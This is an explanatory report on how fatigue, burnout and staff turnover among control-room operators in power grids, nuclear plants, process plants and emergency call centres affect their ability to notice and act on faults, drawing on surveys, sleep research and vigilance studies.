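# Burnout, fatigue and turnover among control-room operators, and their effect on safety oversight

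## What do control-room operators do, and what do fatigue, burnout and turnover mean?

A control-room operator supervises a large technical system, such as a power grid, a nuclear reactor, a pipeline, a chemical plant or a region of airspace, from a desk of screens and telephones. Automatic equipment does most of the minute-to-minute work. The operator monitors it, adjusts it and takes over when something goes wrong. Engineers call this supervisory control, a concept Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed in 1978. A paper from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society divides the operator's work into six functions: planning, programming, monitoring the automation, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience.

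These systems run day and night, so their operators work nights and long shifts. Trained replacements take a long time to find. Regulators and researchers are therefore concerned about fatigue, burnout and turnover. Each could weaken the protection that a human supervisor adds to an automatic system, though the evidence for this is much stronger in some cases than in others.

### An ordinary shift at a grid desk

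The New York Independent System Operator (NYISO) runs the high-voltage grid of New York State. Six operators and a supervisor staff its control room at all hours, and an operator watches about a dozen screens during a 12-hour shift, according to NYISO's *A Select Few*.

Control-room operators' basic task is to keep electricity supply equal to demand. The North American grid runs at a frequency of 60 hertz. When customers draw more power than the generators supply, the frequency falls; when they draw less, it rises. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid standards, describes in *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021) what happens when a large generator fails, as one does daily. In the first seconds, the spinning mass of all the other generators gives up some of its energy and slows the fall in frequency. Governors, which work much like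 a car's cruise control, then raise the output of individual plants and stop the fall, but they do not bring the frequency back to 60 hertz. Software does that over the next minutes by collecting data from the grid every two to six seconds and signaling selected plants to produce more or less. The operator also makes manual adjustments at this stage, then spends between ten minutes and several hours lining up reserves for the next failure.

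The number that the dispatcher watches through all this is the area control error, the gap between what an area is contributing to the grid and what it owes. Leaving aside small corrections for meter and clock errors, the formula is

area control error = (actual flow − scheduled flow) − 10 × B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

where flows into the area count as negative and B, also negative, is the area's share of the duty to support the frequency. Take an area that has agreed to import 300 megawatts and has a B of −50 megawatts per tenth of a hertz. Its meters show 310 megawatts coming in, and the frequency is 60.01. The first bracket gives −10 and the frequency term adds 5, so the error is −5: the area should generate 5 megawatts more. The frequency is slightly high, which on its own would call for generating less. An operator who reads only the frequency display would push the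 wrong way.

Besides balancing supply and demand, operators keep lines, transformers and voltages within safe limits, including the limits that would apply if something else broke. ISO New England, NYISO's neighbour, runs software every few minutes that simulates the loss of each of thousands of components, and its staff prepare a plan for the worst cases, according to ISO New England's *Operate the Power System*. A mandatory standard, NERC's *Transmission Operations*, requires such an assessment of the grid at least once every 30 minutes. *Documenting Real time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020), from ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's regional bodies, stresses that people make the assessment, using figures from the software.

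The standard also requires the operator to start a plan to bring the grid back within limits once monitoring or the half-hourly assessment shows that it has exceeded one. The plan can include instructions to power plants and local utilities, which must comply unless the action is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. As a last resort, the operator deliberately cuts off some customers to save the rest of the grid.

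Most shifts are uneventful. Rey-Becerra, Tegtmeier and colleagues (2026), in *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention*, interviewed six dispatchers at a German energy company. The dispatchers described long, monotonous spells of passive watching, when their attention sagged, followed by sudden failures that brought several tasks and too much information at once. They found the jump from calm to pressure among the most exhausting parts of the job. Six people at one firm cannot show how common this is, but the manager of NYISO's control room describes the same jump when explaining whom he hires, and says that in his experience not everybody can make it.

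Other control rooms divide the work differently. In a pressurised-water reactor, one operator typically looks after the core and another the turbine. When the grid needs the plant to change its output, the core operator adjusts the boron in the cooling water to keep power evenly spread through the core, and the turbine operator sets the turbine's target. They usually have several hours' warning, but according to *The OAPS solution* (2026) the notice is now sometimes under 20 minutes, and they may have time to prepare only one scenario. Air traffic control fits the definition of supervisory control more loosely, since pilots fly the aircraft and controllers give them instructions, but it places much the same demand on the person at the desk.

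### Noticing, understanding, deciding, acting

In 2016 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a framework of human performance, based on a project team's review of thousands of papers and reports. It has five functions: detecting, understanding, decision-making, action and teamwork. The first four form a sequence, and oversight quality is how reliably operators notice a problem, understand it, decide on the right action and carry it out in time. Teamwork is part of all four, because crews notice problems and make decisions by talking to one another.

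*What Does an Energy Control Center Operator (ECCO) Do?*, a trade-press article in T&D World, illustrates the parts of the job with an example. Two circuits feed a city, and a station operator phones to report that the transformer on circuit 1 is on fire. The call makes the problem easy to notice. The control-room operator must then understand which equipment the fire threatens and whether circuit 2 can supply the city alone, decide to disconnect only circuit 1, and carry out that decision. An operator who has done everything right up to the last step can still open the wrong breaker and black out the city.

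In the NRC's framework, that last error is a slip. The person meant to do the right thing but did another, usually during a familiar task and with their attention elsewhere. A lapse is a failure of memory, such as a missed step. Operators may fail to notice a signal because there are too many at once or because it does not stand out. They may misunderstand a situation when they fit the data to a wrong explanation of events and then look only for data that support it. The framework was developed for trained reactor crews who follow written procedures, and where the literature did not link a working condition to a type of error, the team used expert judgement to make the link. It describes well how oversight can fail, but it does not include failure rates.

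Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. An operator can lose it without any alarm sounding. The psychologist Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels, perception, comprehension and projection, and NERC's *Situational Awareness for the System Operator* (2017) applies them to each grid desk. Watching the flow on a line between two areas takes perception and comprehension, while preparing to cut off load before reserves run out also takes projection. Of the four parts of oversight, noticing and understanding produce situation awareness, and deciding depends on it.

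### Fatigue, burnout and turnover

The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air transport, defines fatigue as "a physiological state of reduced mental or physical performance capability". Its definition lists sleep loss, long periods awake, the time of day on the body's internal clock, and workload as causes. A panel of sleep scientists adopted this definition in *Assessing Fatigue Risk in FAA Air Traffic Operations* (2024), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The workload at a control desk can cause two kinds of fatigue in one night, which Rey-Becerra and colleagues distinguish as active fatigue, from too much to do, and passive fatigue, from monotony.

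Burnout is a lasting response to chronic stress at work. Researchers usually measure it with the Maslach Burnout Inventory, a questionnaire devised by the psychologists Christina Maslach and Susan Jackson. The questionnaire covers three dimensions: exhaustion, the sense of having nothing left to give; cynicism, a detached or hostile attitude to the job; and reduced professional efficacy, the feeling of achieving little and doing it badly. Researchers first described burnout in people who serve clients, and later redefined it to cover workers who do not, including most control-room operators.

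The World Health Organization (WHO) uses the same three dimensions in the eleventh revision of its International Classification of Diseases. WHO's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019) classes burnout as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition, and applies the term only to work. *Within- and between-person factor structure of the Oldenburg Burnout Inventory* cites a review of 45 studies that looked for the structure behind answers to the Maslach questionnaire. The review found the most support for the three-part model, but most of the studies had tested no other. Other researchers keep only exhaustion and cynicism as the core and treat the loss of efficacy as a possible consequence. *Burnout subtypes in the German working population* puts the share of workers with burnout at 4–7% and notes that researchers have yet to agree on its definition or its course. Two surveys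 of operators that use different scales may therefore not be counting the same people, and a percentage is hard to interpret without a named scale and cut-off.

Turnover means staff leaving and being replaced. It describes a workforce, unlike fatigue and burnout, which describe a person's state, and its effect depends on how long replacement takes. Candidates at NYISO go through an online test, an interview with a psychologist, an on-site interview and a security check. One operator started six months after applying. New hires may then need several months of training and job shadowing before they can run a desk. A headcount can obscure this delay because it may include people still in training. The FAA panel's count of 13,367 people in controller jobs in one pay period of 2023 included trainees and academy students as well as fully certified controllers.

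A dispatcher whose control room is two people short might cover extra nights. By the third in a row, she has slept badly and is slow to answer an alarm. This is fatigue, and a few good nights at home would relieve it. After a year of this, she comes back from two weeks' leave still drained, expects nothing from management's promises and doubts that her work does any good. She now has burnout, which took months to build, and the conditions that caused it are still there when she returns. Recovery is slow; *Coaching leaders toward favorable trajectories of burnout and engagement* notes that people with severe burnout often need a long recovery period. If she then resigns, that is turnover. The control room is now three people short, and rest won't fix the shortage because she has to be replaced by someone trained for the job.

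An operator can be fatigued, burned out and about to leave the job at the same time. This overlap makes research harder, because a fatigued operator and a burned-out one may give the same answer to a question about exhaustion. Researchers can tell them apart only by asking again after both have had proper rest.

### The operator as a safety barrier

Safety engineers call anything that can stop a fault from causing harm a barrier. A power grid has automatic barriers, including relays that disconnect customers within seconds if the frequency falls too far. Operators are also a barrier, and they can deal with cases that the software and procedures don't cover. The NRC's framework includes such cases, in which operators rely on what they know.

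Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, also describe human oversight of AI systems as a safety layer in which people monitor and intervene. They judge it by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. They write about newer overseers, such as the people whom the European Union's AI Act requires to watch over high-risk AI, but their warning also applies to older control rooms. An organisation that makes people responsible for oversight has only the illusion of control unless they have both the understanding to see that action is necessary and the power to take it.

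It is hard to spot when operators have become less able to prevent accidents. Everyday generator failures do not test them much, since governors and software handle the first minutes, and emergencies that only a person can stop are rare. As an example with invented numbers, a control room that meets one such emergency every two years faces five in a decade. A fresh and complete crew that fails in 1 of every 100 emergencies has a 95% chance of handling all five, while a worn-down crew that fails in 5 of every 100 has a 77% chance. Managers who judge their staffing by the absence of accidents would therefore usually see nothing wrong with the worn-down crew.

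The protection can weaken in three ways. First, the desk may have its full crew, but fatigue or burnout makes them worse at one or more of the four parts of oversight. Second, there may be fewer operators, so that even if everyone is rested and capable, each has more to watch, sometimes in combined positions, where one person works two or more desks. Third, the operators may be less experienced. Understanding depends on a mental model of the system, which operators build up through experience, as Svensson (2025) points out in *Being in Control*, a Swedish thesis on power-system control rooms. A newcomer may therefore understand less than a veteran from the same screens. Turnover leaves fewer operators until the vacancy is filled, and a less experienced crew for some time after.

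A control room that loses staff usually asks the remaining operators to work overtime, so it becomes short-handed, tired and, once recruits arrive, inexperienced within the same year or two. Finding more errors in understaffed rooms therefore doesn't show which of these problems caused them. The distinction matters because tired operators need rest, short-handed rooms need recruits, and inexperienced operators mostly need time and training.

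## How strained are the people who run grids, reactors and process plants?

A manager choosing between rest, recruitment and training would want to know how exhausted the operators are, how many hours they work and how many leave each year. Air traffic control probably comes closest to having all three figures. Elsewhere, researchers have mostly interviewed small groups of operators or surveyed volunteers. Most published staffing figures there cover whole industries, in which control-room operators are a small minority.

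### What grid operators report

The most direct evidence on grid operators comes from a survey of 20 people, reported in *An Analysis of Grid Operator Survey Responses* (Fallon, Jefferson and Andersen, 2022). The researchers, at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, suspected that control rooms were slow to adopt new software because its designers did not understand the operators' difficulties. They asked what makes errors more likely during a shift, including weaknesses in the operator, in the technology and in how the two work together. The most common answers were inexperience, high mental workload and fatigue.

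The survey's twenty respondents are too few to estimate a rate for the thousands who do this job, and the way the team recruited them may have biased the answers. Before the survey began, Andersen, Jefferson and Fallon (2021) gave a presentation, *Human Factors, Human-Machine Teaming, and the Cognitive Science of Real-Time Operations*, in which they asked for utilities that could spare operators for about an hour. Control rooms badly short of staff would have found this hardest, so the survey may have missed the most strained crews. On the other hand, the presenters had already used operator fatigue as their example of a weakness, and people may report fatigue more readily when asked about it. The survey also recorded only opinions, whereas researchers in pipeline and petrochemical control rooms have measured sleep or reaction times.

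German data point the same way but are no more precise. Rey-Becerra and colleagues, who interviewed the six dispatchers described earlier, cite a 2024 national survey in which energy supply had the second-largest rise in work-related mental stress of any industry. Around 45% of employees said their stress had increased over the past two years. The researchers say this applies especially to control-room operators but give no separate figure for them. The 45% would also include people whose stress rose only from low to moderate, so it doesn't show how many were highly stressed.

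The same team translated two questionnaires on mental strain into German and tested them, along with a third, on 96 volunteers. Each volunteer had to keep two simulated fuel tanks at a set level, once as the only task and once while also monitoring a system and handling messages. With all three tasks, people were tenser and less absorbed in the work, scoring 3.56 for absorption on a six-point scale, against 4.05 with the single task. The experiment shows that the questionnaires can detect a heavier workload, but none of the volunteers was a dispatcher, and the sessions started at 10:00, 13:00 and 16:00, so it didn't test night work. The team has since used the questionnaires in real workplaces, which could produce the missing figures.

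The largest survey of American utility workers is older. In 2019 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which utilities fund, and the National Safety Council surveyed 1,375 employees at 20 worksites of five companies for *Fatigue Management in the Electric Utility Industry*. They also asked managers about schedules. At 40% of the worksites, people worked beyond their planned hours at least once a week. Only about half of the employees agreed that their employer saw fatigue as a safety issue. Many said that storm repairs and unplanned outages impaired their problem solving, situation awareness and decisions.

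These results are useful as history, but they describe utility workers in general, including those in construction, maintenance and power plants as well as control centres. Much of the overtime came from restoring power after storms. The companies had volunteered and were already paying for EPRI's research on occupational health, so they may have managed fatigue better than most. Response rates at the sites ranged from 33% to 100%.

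### Counting hours, vacancies and departures

Grid crews are small, so a few resignations can change everyone's hours. Andersen and colleagues put a typical shift at three to five dispatchers, who work 12 hours at a time and rotate between days and nights. A control room with four desks has to fill 672 desk-hours a week, which takes 17 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for leave, sickness or training. If two resign, the other 15 must average almost 45 hours, about 11% of them overtime. The loss of two people would not show up in a survey of the whole electricity industry, despite its large effect on that control room.

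Great Britain has one of the more detailed recent workforce counts. Energy & Utility Skills' *Electricity Transmission Industry Workforce Planning* (2025) covers 25,053 people, of whom 7,495 work for the three companies that own the transmission network. For their forecast, the planners assumed voluntary turnover of 5% a year in every occupation at those companies, so the figure is not evidence of turnover in control rooms. The count doesn't list control-room staff separately, and the National Energy System Operator, which balances Britain's supply and demand, did not take part.

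The same count shows that 69% of the transmission companies' staff have been with their employer for five years or less. Growth is likely to explain much of this, since the companies have been hiring ahead of the country's largest ever investment in the network. Turnover of 5% a year would replace only about a quarter of the staff in five years, and retirements at the forecast rate another 7%. The other newcomers must have filled new jobs, unless many more people have been leaving than the planners assumed. Newcomers lack experience whether they fill new jobs or replace people who left, but a growing company still has its veterans to teach them.

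American figures on the "energy workforce" need more caution. Nearly half of power engineers have changed jobs or left the industry since 2021, and 15% plan to retire in the next decade, according to *Future Needs of the Energy Workforce* (2025), the IEEE Power & Energy Society's summary of research with the consulting firm Kearney. The trade site Electric Energy Online (2026) repeated the first figure in a warning about grid reliability and gave burnout as one of the reasons. Power engineers mostly design, plan and build electrical systems, and few of them sit at a control desk. The figure also combines people who left the industry with people who changed employers within it, and the society's summary does not state how many engineers answered. The figure therefore doesn't show how many dispatchers have resigned, or how many did so because of burnout.

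An article in Power Magazine about skill shortages cites a US Bureau of Labor Statistics projection that employment of power plant operators, distributors and dispatchers will fall by 10%. That category combines people who run power stations with those who run the grid. The projection also estimates only how many posts employers will need, so it is compatible with either a surplus or a severe shortage of trained dispatchers.

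The workforce figures above are not enough to calculate a reliable fill rate or turnover rate for North American grid control rooms, but better data would not be hard to collect. NERC certifies system operators and, to set its examinations, already surveys them across North America about their tasks. It could also ask them about overtime, vacancies at their desks and plans to leave.

### Why grid work is getting harder

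The evidence that the job has changed is stronger. Very large customers are connecting to the grid quickly. A speaker at a workshop recorded in National Academies' *What Keeps Grid Operators Up at Night?* (2025) described single connections of 500 megawatts to 1 gigawatt that reach full operation in under a year. Many of the new loads are data centres, which can disconnect suddenly. In February 2025, according to a NERC report covered by Utility Dive, a transmission fault in the eastern grid led data centres to cut their demand by 1.8 gigawatts, more than the output of a large nuclear reactor. Operators prepare constantly for the loss of a generator, but losing this much demand raises the grid's frequency instead of lowering it, so plants have to reduce their output.

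Supply has also become less predictable. Another speaker at the workshop noted that the plants replacing retired ones tend to depend on the weather and have not arrived fast enough to fill the gap. Some new generation, such as rooftop solar, is on customers' premises, and control-room operators often see it only as a change in demand. Simonelli (2025), presenting a survey of operations planning for EPRI, lists weather-driven changes in this hidden generation among the difficulties. In New York, NYISO projects that emergency procedures will be in use for about three times as many hours in 2034 as in 2026. These procedures include emergency imports, voltage reductions and public appeals to save power, so tasks operators once performed rarely would become more routine.

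More equipment on the grid also means more alarms. Stevens Adams and Hannigan (2016), in *Defining Expertise in the Electric Grid Control Room*, expected new sensors and two-way communication to bring extra alarms and possibly slower responses. Some alarms are false, some need no action, and some keep sounding after the operator has dealt with the cause. One fault can also set off a series of alarms. Fallon (2026), in *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC*, describes training sessions with operators from four utilities in which alarms were still a problem. Rotating between desks made them harder to manage, and the team proposed uniform terms and help files linked to each alarm. Counting alarms per shift at the same desk over several years would better test whether the burden has grown.

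All this has plausibly made operators more tired and more likely to leave, but this is an inference. A Connecticut official at the workshop spoke of rising anxiety among grid operators and consumers, but "grid operator" often means a company, such as ISO New England, whose chief executive was also on the panel, so the remark may not have been about control-room staff. John Moura of NERC is speaking just as broadly when he says, in a report by the American Public Power Association (2026), that system operators and generators must now do things they were never designed to do at this scale and pace. Robb (2026) told Congress on behalf of NERC that many measures of grid performance were strong even as demand outgrew supply and close calls occurred. Good performance doesn't rule out strain, since crews can keep a grid reliable for some time by working harder.

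### Reactors and process plants

The best recent evidence on reactor operators identifies what they find stressful but does not measure how stressed they are. In *Identifying NPP operator stressors using grounded theory*, Wang, Tao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 operators at Chinese nuclear plants, from control-room operators to shift supervisors, for 30 to 40 minutes each. The operators had an average of 12.4 years' experience. The team used grounded theory, in which researchers label passages of the interviews and group the labels into themes instead of testing a theory chosen beforehand. They found seven groups of stressors in 19 of the interviews, then checked the remaining six and found no important new theme.

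| Source of stress | Passages | What operators described |
|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | 52 | Several tasks at once; steps where a mistake affects safety |
| Sudden changes and emergencies | 36 | Unexpected events; managing an accident |
| Shifts and sustained work | 33 | Long spells of tasks; changing shifts; nights |
| Alarms | 29 | Many alarms at once; false alarms |
| Screens and controls | 27 | Constant switching; vital readings deep in menus |
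| Dealing with errors | 18 | Analysis, recovery and paperwork after a mistake |
| Communication | 16 | Unclear roles; late or incomplete information |

Only seven of these 211 passages concern night work, but it could still be a major cause of strain, because the counts record how often a subject came up, not how badly it affected anyone. The interviewers also influenced the counts. Three experts had advised them to concentrate on interfaces, complex tasks, emergencies and teamwork, which probably helps explain why complex tasks lead the table. The plants use two recent reactor designs, the EPR and the AP1000, with digital control rooms. Operators at older plants, which have fixed panels of dials and switches, would mention menus less.

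After a mistake, an operator has to help analyse it, document it and watch the system more closely for a while. This extra work is easy to overlook in a count of hours or staff. Wang and colleagues describe a loop in which the work and the frustration that comes with it raise stress and make another error more likely. This fits what the operators told them, though interviews on a single occasion cannot show that one error led to the next.

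Many models estimate risk in process plants, but few studies measure the operators themselves. *Intelligent chemical production mode occupational health risk identification, assessment and intervention study* (Shen and Xu, 2026) examined one highly automated petrochemical site in China. It combined interviews, workshops and monitoring data in a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which probabilities describe how strongly each factor influences the next. Errors in operating instructions, gaps in monitoring and how often operators faced too much information affected the estimated health risk most. The model was right 88.2% of the time on later data, and estimated risk fell during a six-month programme of improvements. Because the study covered only one site, other changes during those months may explain the fall, and the estimates don't show how many operators were exhausted.

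Shen and Xu also suggest that data are scarce because most research on process safety treats operators as possible causes of accidents, and much less of it examines how the work affects their health. Open-ended questions may not fill the gap. *The double-edged sword of rotational shift work* reports interviews with shift workers in Saudi Arabia's petrochemical industry, who did not raise the safety concerns common in research on shift work. The researchers suggest that workers regard safety as the company's responsibility and notice it only when it fails. The interviews were not specifically with control-room staff, and workers' silence about fatigue could equally mean that it had become normal to them. Direct questions would help, and Mokarami and co-workers have developed a task-load scale specifically for process control-room operators.

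### Emergency call centres and a road tunnel

Emergency dispatching, a related job, has much better measurements of burnout. Poland's emergency call-takers and dispatchers answer calls, find out what has happened and pass the case to ambulance, fire or police services. Like control-room operators, they work 12-hour day and night shifts at a desk, and a slow or mistaken decision can lead to a death. However, they do not supervise an automated process, and they face strain from distressed or abusive callers that grid operators seldom experience.

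*Burnout and Perceived Stress of Polish Emergency Call Takers and Dispatchers* (Makara-Studzińska, Załuski and Adamczyk, 2021) is based on 546 usable questionnaires, out of 800 sent, from 14 of the country's 17 centres. It used the Link Burnout Questionnaire, which scores exhaustion, worsening relations with the people served, a sense of ineffectiveness, and disappointment with the job, each from 6 to 36. The median exhaustion score was 21 among people aged 25 to 35 and 22 among those over 40. Scores at that level mean that, on average, people have such feelings between once a month and once a week. The questionnaire's norms class 21 as average and 22 as high, so a one-point change in scores could greatly change the percentage of people with "high" exhaustion.

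Dispatchers who worked more shifts a month reported more stress, and higher stress was associated with more exhaustion. About a fifth worked more than 15 shifts a month, or at least 192 hours. The researchers also cite significant staff shortages and shifts in which one person takes up to 350 calls, which would be about one every two minutes for 12 hours.

The results on experience are harder to interpret, because dispatchers with fewer years in the job tended to be more exhausted and more disappointed, yet the over-40s were more exhausted than the younger group. Part of the explanation may be that the survey could not reach dispatchers who had already quit. Polish dispatchers stay three to four years on average, so those with long service are the ones who could tolerate the work. The survey also took place between January and May 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic reached Poland. To separate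 these effects, researchers would have to follow the same recruits for several years, including those who resign.

A study of road-tunnel operators shows how misleading comparisons between jobs can be. Šimůnková, Kozáková and Hon (2026), in *Perceived stress, coping strategies, HRV-based stress index, and attentional performance*, tested 30 men at one Czech control centre using the Perceived Stress Scale, a ten-question measure that runs from 0 to 40. The median score was 21, and 26 of the men scored in the moderate range, which runs from 14 to 26 and so covers people in quite different states. The Polish researchers used the same scale and found medians of 14 for men and 17 for women.

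The male tunnel operators reported more stress than the male emergency dispatchers, but the difference may not come from their jobs. Age doesn't explain it, because the tunnel operators were older and, among the Polish dispatchers, people in their early forties reported less stress than younger ones. However, the scale measures how unpredictable and overwhelming life has seemed over the past month, at home as well as at work. The two groups also answered in different countries, in different languages and more than five years apart. To find out whether the job explains the gap, researchers would have to ask both groups the same questions about their work, at the same point in the shift cycle.

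## How does fatigue make an operator miss a warning?

In surveys, grid operators name fatigue among the most common causes of error, but surveys cannot show how fatigue leads to errors. Sleep researchers can study this more directly by keeping volunteers awake, shortening their sleep or testing them at four in the morning. Their experiments separate five causes of impaired performance: hours awake, sleep debt, time of day, time spent on one task, and grogginess after waking. An operator working several night shifts in a row can be affected by all five at once.

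### Hours awake and sleep debt

The need for sleep grows while people are awake and falls while they sleep. According to the sleep scientists on the FAA panel, people who have been awake for 20 to 24 hours perform about as badly as they would with a blood alcohol level of 0.08–0.10%. The legal limit for drivers in most American states is 0.08%.

Researchers usually measure how sleep loss affects attention with the psychomotor vigilance test. Lim and Dinges (2008) describe it in *Sleep Deprivation and Vigilant Attention*. A volunteer watches a small box on a screen for ten minutes. A counter starts running in the box at random intervals of two to ten seconds, and the volunteer presses a button to stop it. A response slower than half a second counts as a lapse, and a press when no counter is showing counts as a false start. After sleep loss, volunteers respond more slowly, lapse more often,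 make more false starts and get worse faster over the ten minutes. They are briefly asleep during some of the longer lapses.

According to Lim and Dinges, an involuntary drive to fall asleep competes with a deliberate effort to stay awake, which makes performance erratic. A sleep-deprived operator may answer four alarms promptly and miss the fifth, so a few good responses early in a shift are weak evidence that the operator will catch later alarms.

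Sleep loss harms performance most on dull tasks. Lim and Dinges suggest that a complicated problem holds a person's attention by itself, whereas staying with a dull one takes effort, which sleep loss undermines. Tucker et al. (2009), in *The Variable Response-Stimulus Interval Effect*, found that sleep deprivation weakened attention over minutes but left intact the ability to prepare for a signal over a few seconds. A tired operator who has just started a pump and is waiting for the pressure to rise may therefore react almost normally when it does, but still miss an unexpected fall in pressure on another line.

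Fatigue also worsens memory and judgement. The FAA panel reports that tired people often speed up and become less accurate.

Few operators stay awake for 24 hours, but many lose an hour or two of sleep night after night. According to the panel, spending four hours in bed for two nights, or six hours for seven nights, impairs people about as much as a night without sleep. In *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003), researchers gave 66 volunteers three, five, seven or nine hours in bed a night for a week. Lapses increased steadily throughout the week in the three-hour group.

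Lapses in attention can also increase faster as sleep restriction continues, so a schedule that seems tolerable after one week may not be after two. *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction* compared people sleeping 5 hours and 6.5 hours a night. In the first week, lapses increased at nearly the same rate in both groups (slopes of 1.78 and 1.77). In the second week, the slope rose to 4.75 in the 5-hour group but only to 1.90 in the 6.5-hour group.

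The FAA panel warns that people who chronically sleep too little cannot tell how impaired they are, so they may declare themselves fit for duty when they are not. A quick check at the start of a shift might not catch them either. In *Regular napping mitigates the onset of cognitive fatigue*, volunteers who had built up a sleep debt over a working week reacted as fast as well-rested ones in Friday's first ten-minute test, but were significantly slower in the last one. Volunteers with the same debt who took naps did not slow down significantly. Recovering from sleep debt often takes more than two nights, and after one long sleep some abilities recover at first but fade quickly as the day goes on.

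### The body clock and the minutes after waking

During the day, the body clock hides much of the growing need for sleep. It promotes wakefulness most strongly in the early evening and least in the early morning (Van Dongen and Dinges, 2005), so an office worker who has been up for 14 hours at nine in the evening can feel quite alert. At night the clock's effect weakens while the need for sleep keeps rising. The FAA panel puts the strongest drive to sleep at roughly 03:00 to 06:00, and finds that sleep loss and the time of night together do far more harm than either alone.

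The body clock also makes it hard to fall asleep early. It promotes wakefulness most strongly just before a person's usual bedtime, so an operator who goes to bed early before a dawn shift may lie awake for an hour or two. Rotations whose start times move earlier through the week, such as air traffic control's 2-2-1 schedule, have this problem.

A nap reduces the need for sleep but causes a short period of grogginess on waking, which researchers call sleep inertia. *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings* (Kovac, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) lists slower reactions and poorer problem-solving and decision-making among its effects. Studies' estimates of how long it lasts range from a few minutes to two hours. According to the FAA panel, it is worst in the first 20 to 30 minutes, when a person can perform worse than after 24 hours without sleep. Waking from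 deep sleep, waking in the early hours of the morning and having a sleep debt all make it more severe.

Sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, also affects dull work most. In the experiment reported in *Morning Sleep Inertia in Alertness and Performance*, it lasted well over two hours, reduced alertness most, and impaired easy tasks more than a demanding memory task. Kovac and colleagues cite an air crash that killed 158 people after the captain napped in the cockpit and took the controls without following the procedure for such rests. Ambulance staff also blamed sleep inertia for sending the wrong team to an emergency. A control-room supervisor woken by telephone at 04:00 and asked whether to shut down a plant would be in much the same position.

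### Watching for something that rarely happens

Even a rested person gets worse over time at watching for rare signals. In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why its radar operators were missing German submarines. He built a laboratory version of the job, in which observers watched for two hours as a pointer moved round a blank white face in regular steps, and reported its occasional double jumps. Their detection rate fell steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025). This decline is called the vigilance decrement. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that it typically appears within 20 to 35 minutes, with half of the loss in the first 15.

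Mackworth also tested ways to prevent the decline in vigilance. According to the history in *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a telephone call, a half-hour break or information about how well the observer was doing reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay special attention had no effect. If the same is true of operators, a supervisor will help the night crew more by telephoning them than by telling them to stay alert.

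Early explanations held that a monotonous display dulls the mind until it stops responding. Many later researchers took the opposite view, that monitoring is hard work, stressful, and uses up a limited capacity. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* groups these theories under "resource depletion". Others emphasise boredom and wandering thoughts. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single theory will explain all the data, since each fits some of it and several causes can operate together. If the effort theories are even partly right, a quiet shift does not rest the operator. The German dispatchers who described their attention sagging during long, monotonous spells may have been tired by the watching itself.

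### Failing to see a signal, or declining to act on it

An operator who starts to miss signals may have become worse at telling them from ordinary readings, or may have started to require stronger evidence before reporting them. Signal detection theory distinguishes between these two explanations.

Suppose that every reading leaves the operator with an impression of how abnormal it is. Normal readings average zero on this scale and real faults average something higher, but both vary, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. The operator acts whenever the impression passes some threshold. The hit rate is the share of real faults that lead to action, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal readings that do. The distance between the two averages is the sensitivity, written d′:

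d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations. For a fresh operator with 90% hits and 10% false alarms, z is 1.28 and −1.28, so d′ is 2.56. The threshold is z of the false-alarm rate with its sign reversed, here 1.28. The table compares this operator with two others, using invented rates, and applies the rates to 2,000 readings of which 20 are real faults.

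| Operator | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold | Faults caught, of 20 | Normal readings acted on, of 1,980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 1.28 | 18 | 198 |
| Tired | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 1.28 | 14 | 198 |
| Reluctant | 75% | 3% | 2.56 | 1.88 | 15 | 59 |

The tired operator and the reluctant operator miss almost the same number of faults, so a manager who counted only misses could not tell them apart. The tired operator has become worse at distinguishing faults from normal readings, while the reluctant operator distinguishes them as well as ever but waits for stronger evidence before intervening. The reluctant operator's caution can look like good judgement, because one in five of their interventions concerns a real fault, compared with one in twelve of the fresh operator's.

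Psychologists have argued since 1963 about whether people on a long watch raise their threshold for reporting a signal or become less sensitive to signals. That year Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that watchers raised their threshold, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found that sensitivity fell. Klein and Feltmate trace the argument from there. By the late 1970s the evidence favoured Broadbent and Gregory. A rising threshold nearly always explained at least part of the decline in detection, and sensitivity seemed to fall mainly when events came quickly and the watcher had to compare each one with a remembered standard. A 1995 review of 138 experimental conditions then found that sensitivity fell in a much wider range of tasks.

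Thomson and co-workers objected that many of these losses of sensitivity could be artefacts. Modern vigilance tasks are often so easy that watchers raise hardly any false alarms. When the threshold rises, the false-alarm rate has no room to fall, so only the hit rate drops and the formula gives a lower sensitivity. The team tested this by asking volunteers to respond to the names of four-legged creatures, and mixed in names of other creatures to tempt them into false alarms. When the team compared the targets with these decoys alone, the loss of sensitivity disappeared but the higher threshold remained. Klein and Feltmate accept that such artefacts occur but think it goes too far to reject losses of sensitivity altogether.

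The operator may also simply stop looking. Someone who daydreams or dozes for a minute neither detects warnings nor raises false alarms during the lapse, and this is hard to distinguish statistically from a higher threshold combined with lower sensitivity. Hemmerich and colleagues report that the first study to use a recent method of separating the three effects found evidence for all of them, but that later studies using it confirmed only the higher threshold and the lapses.

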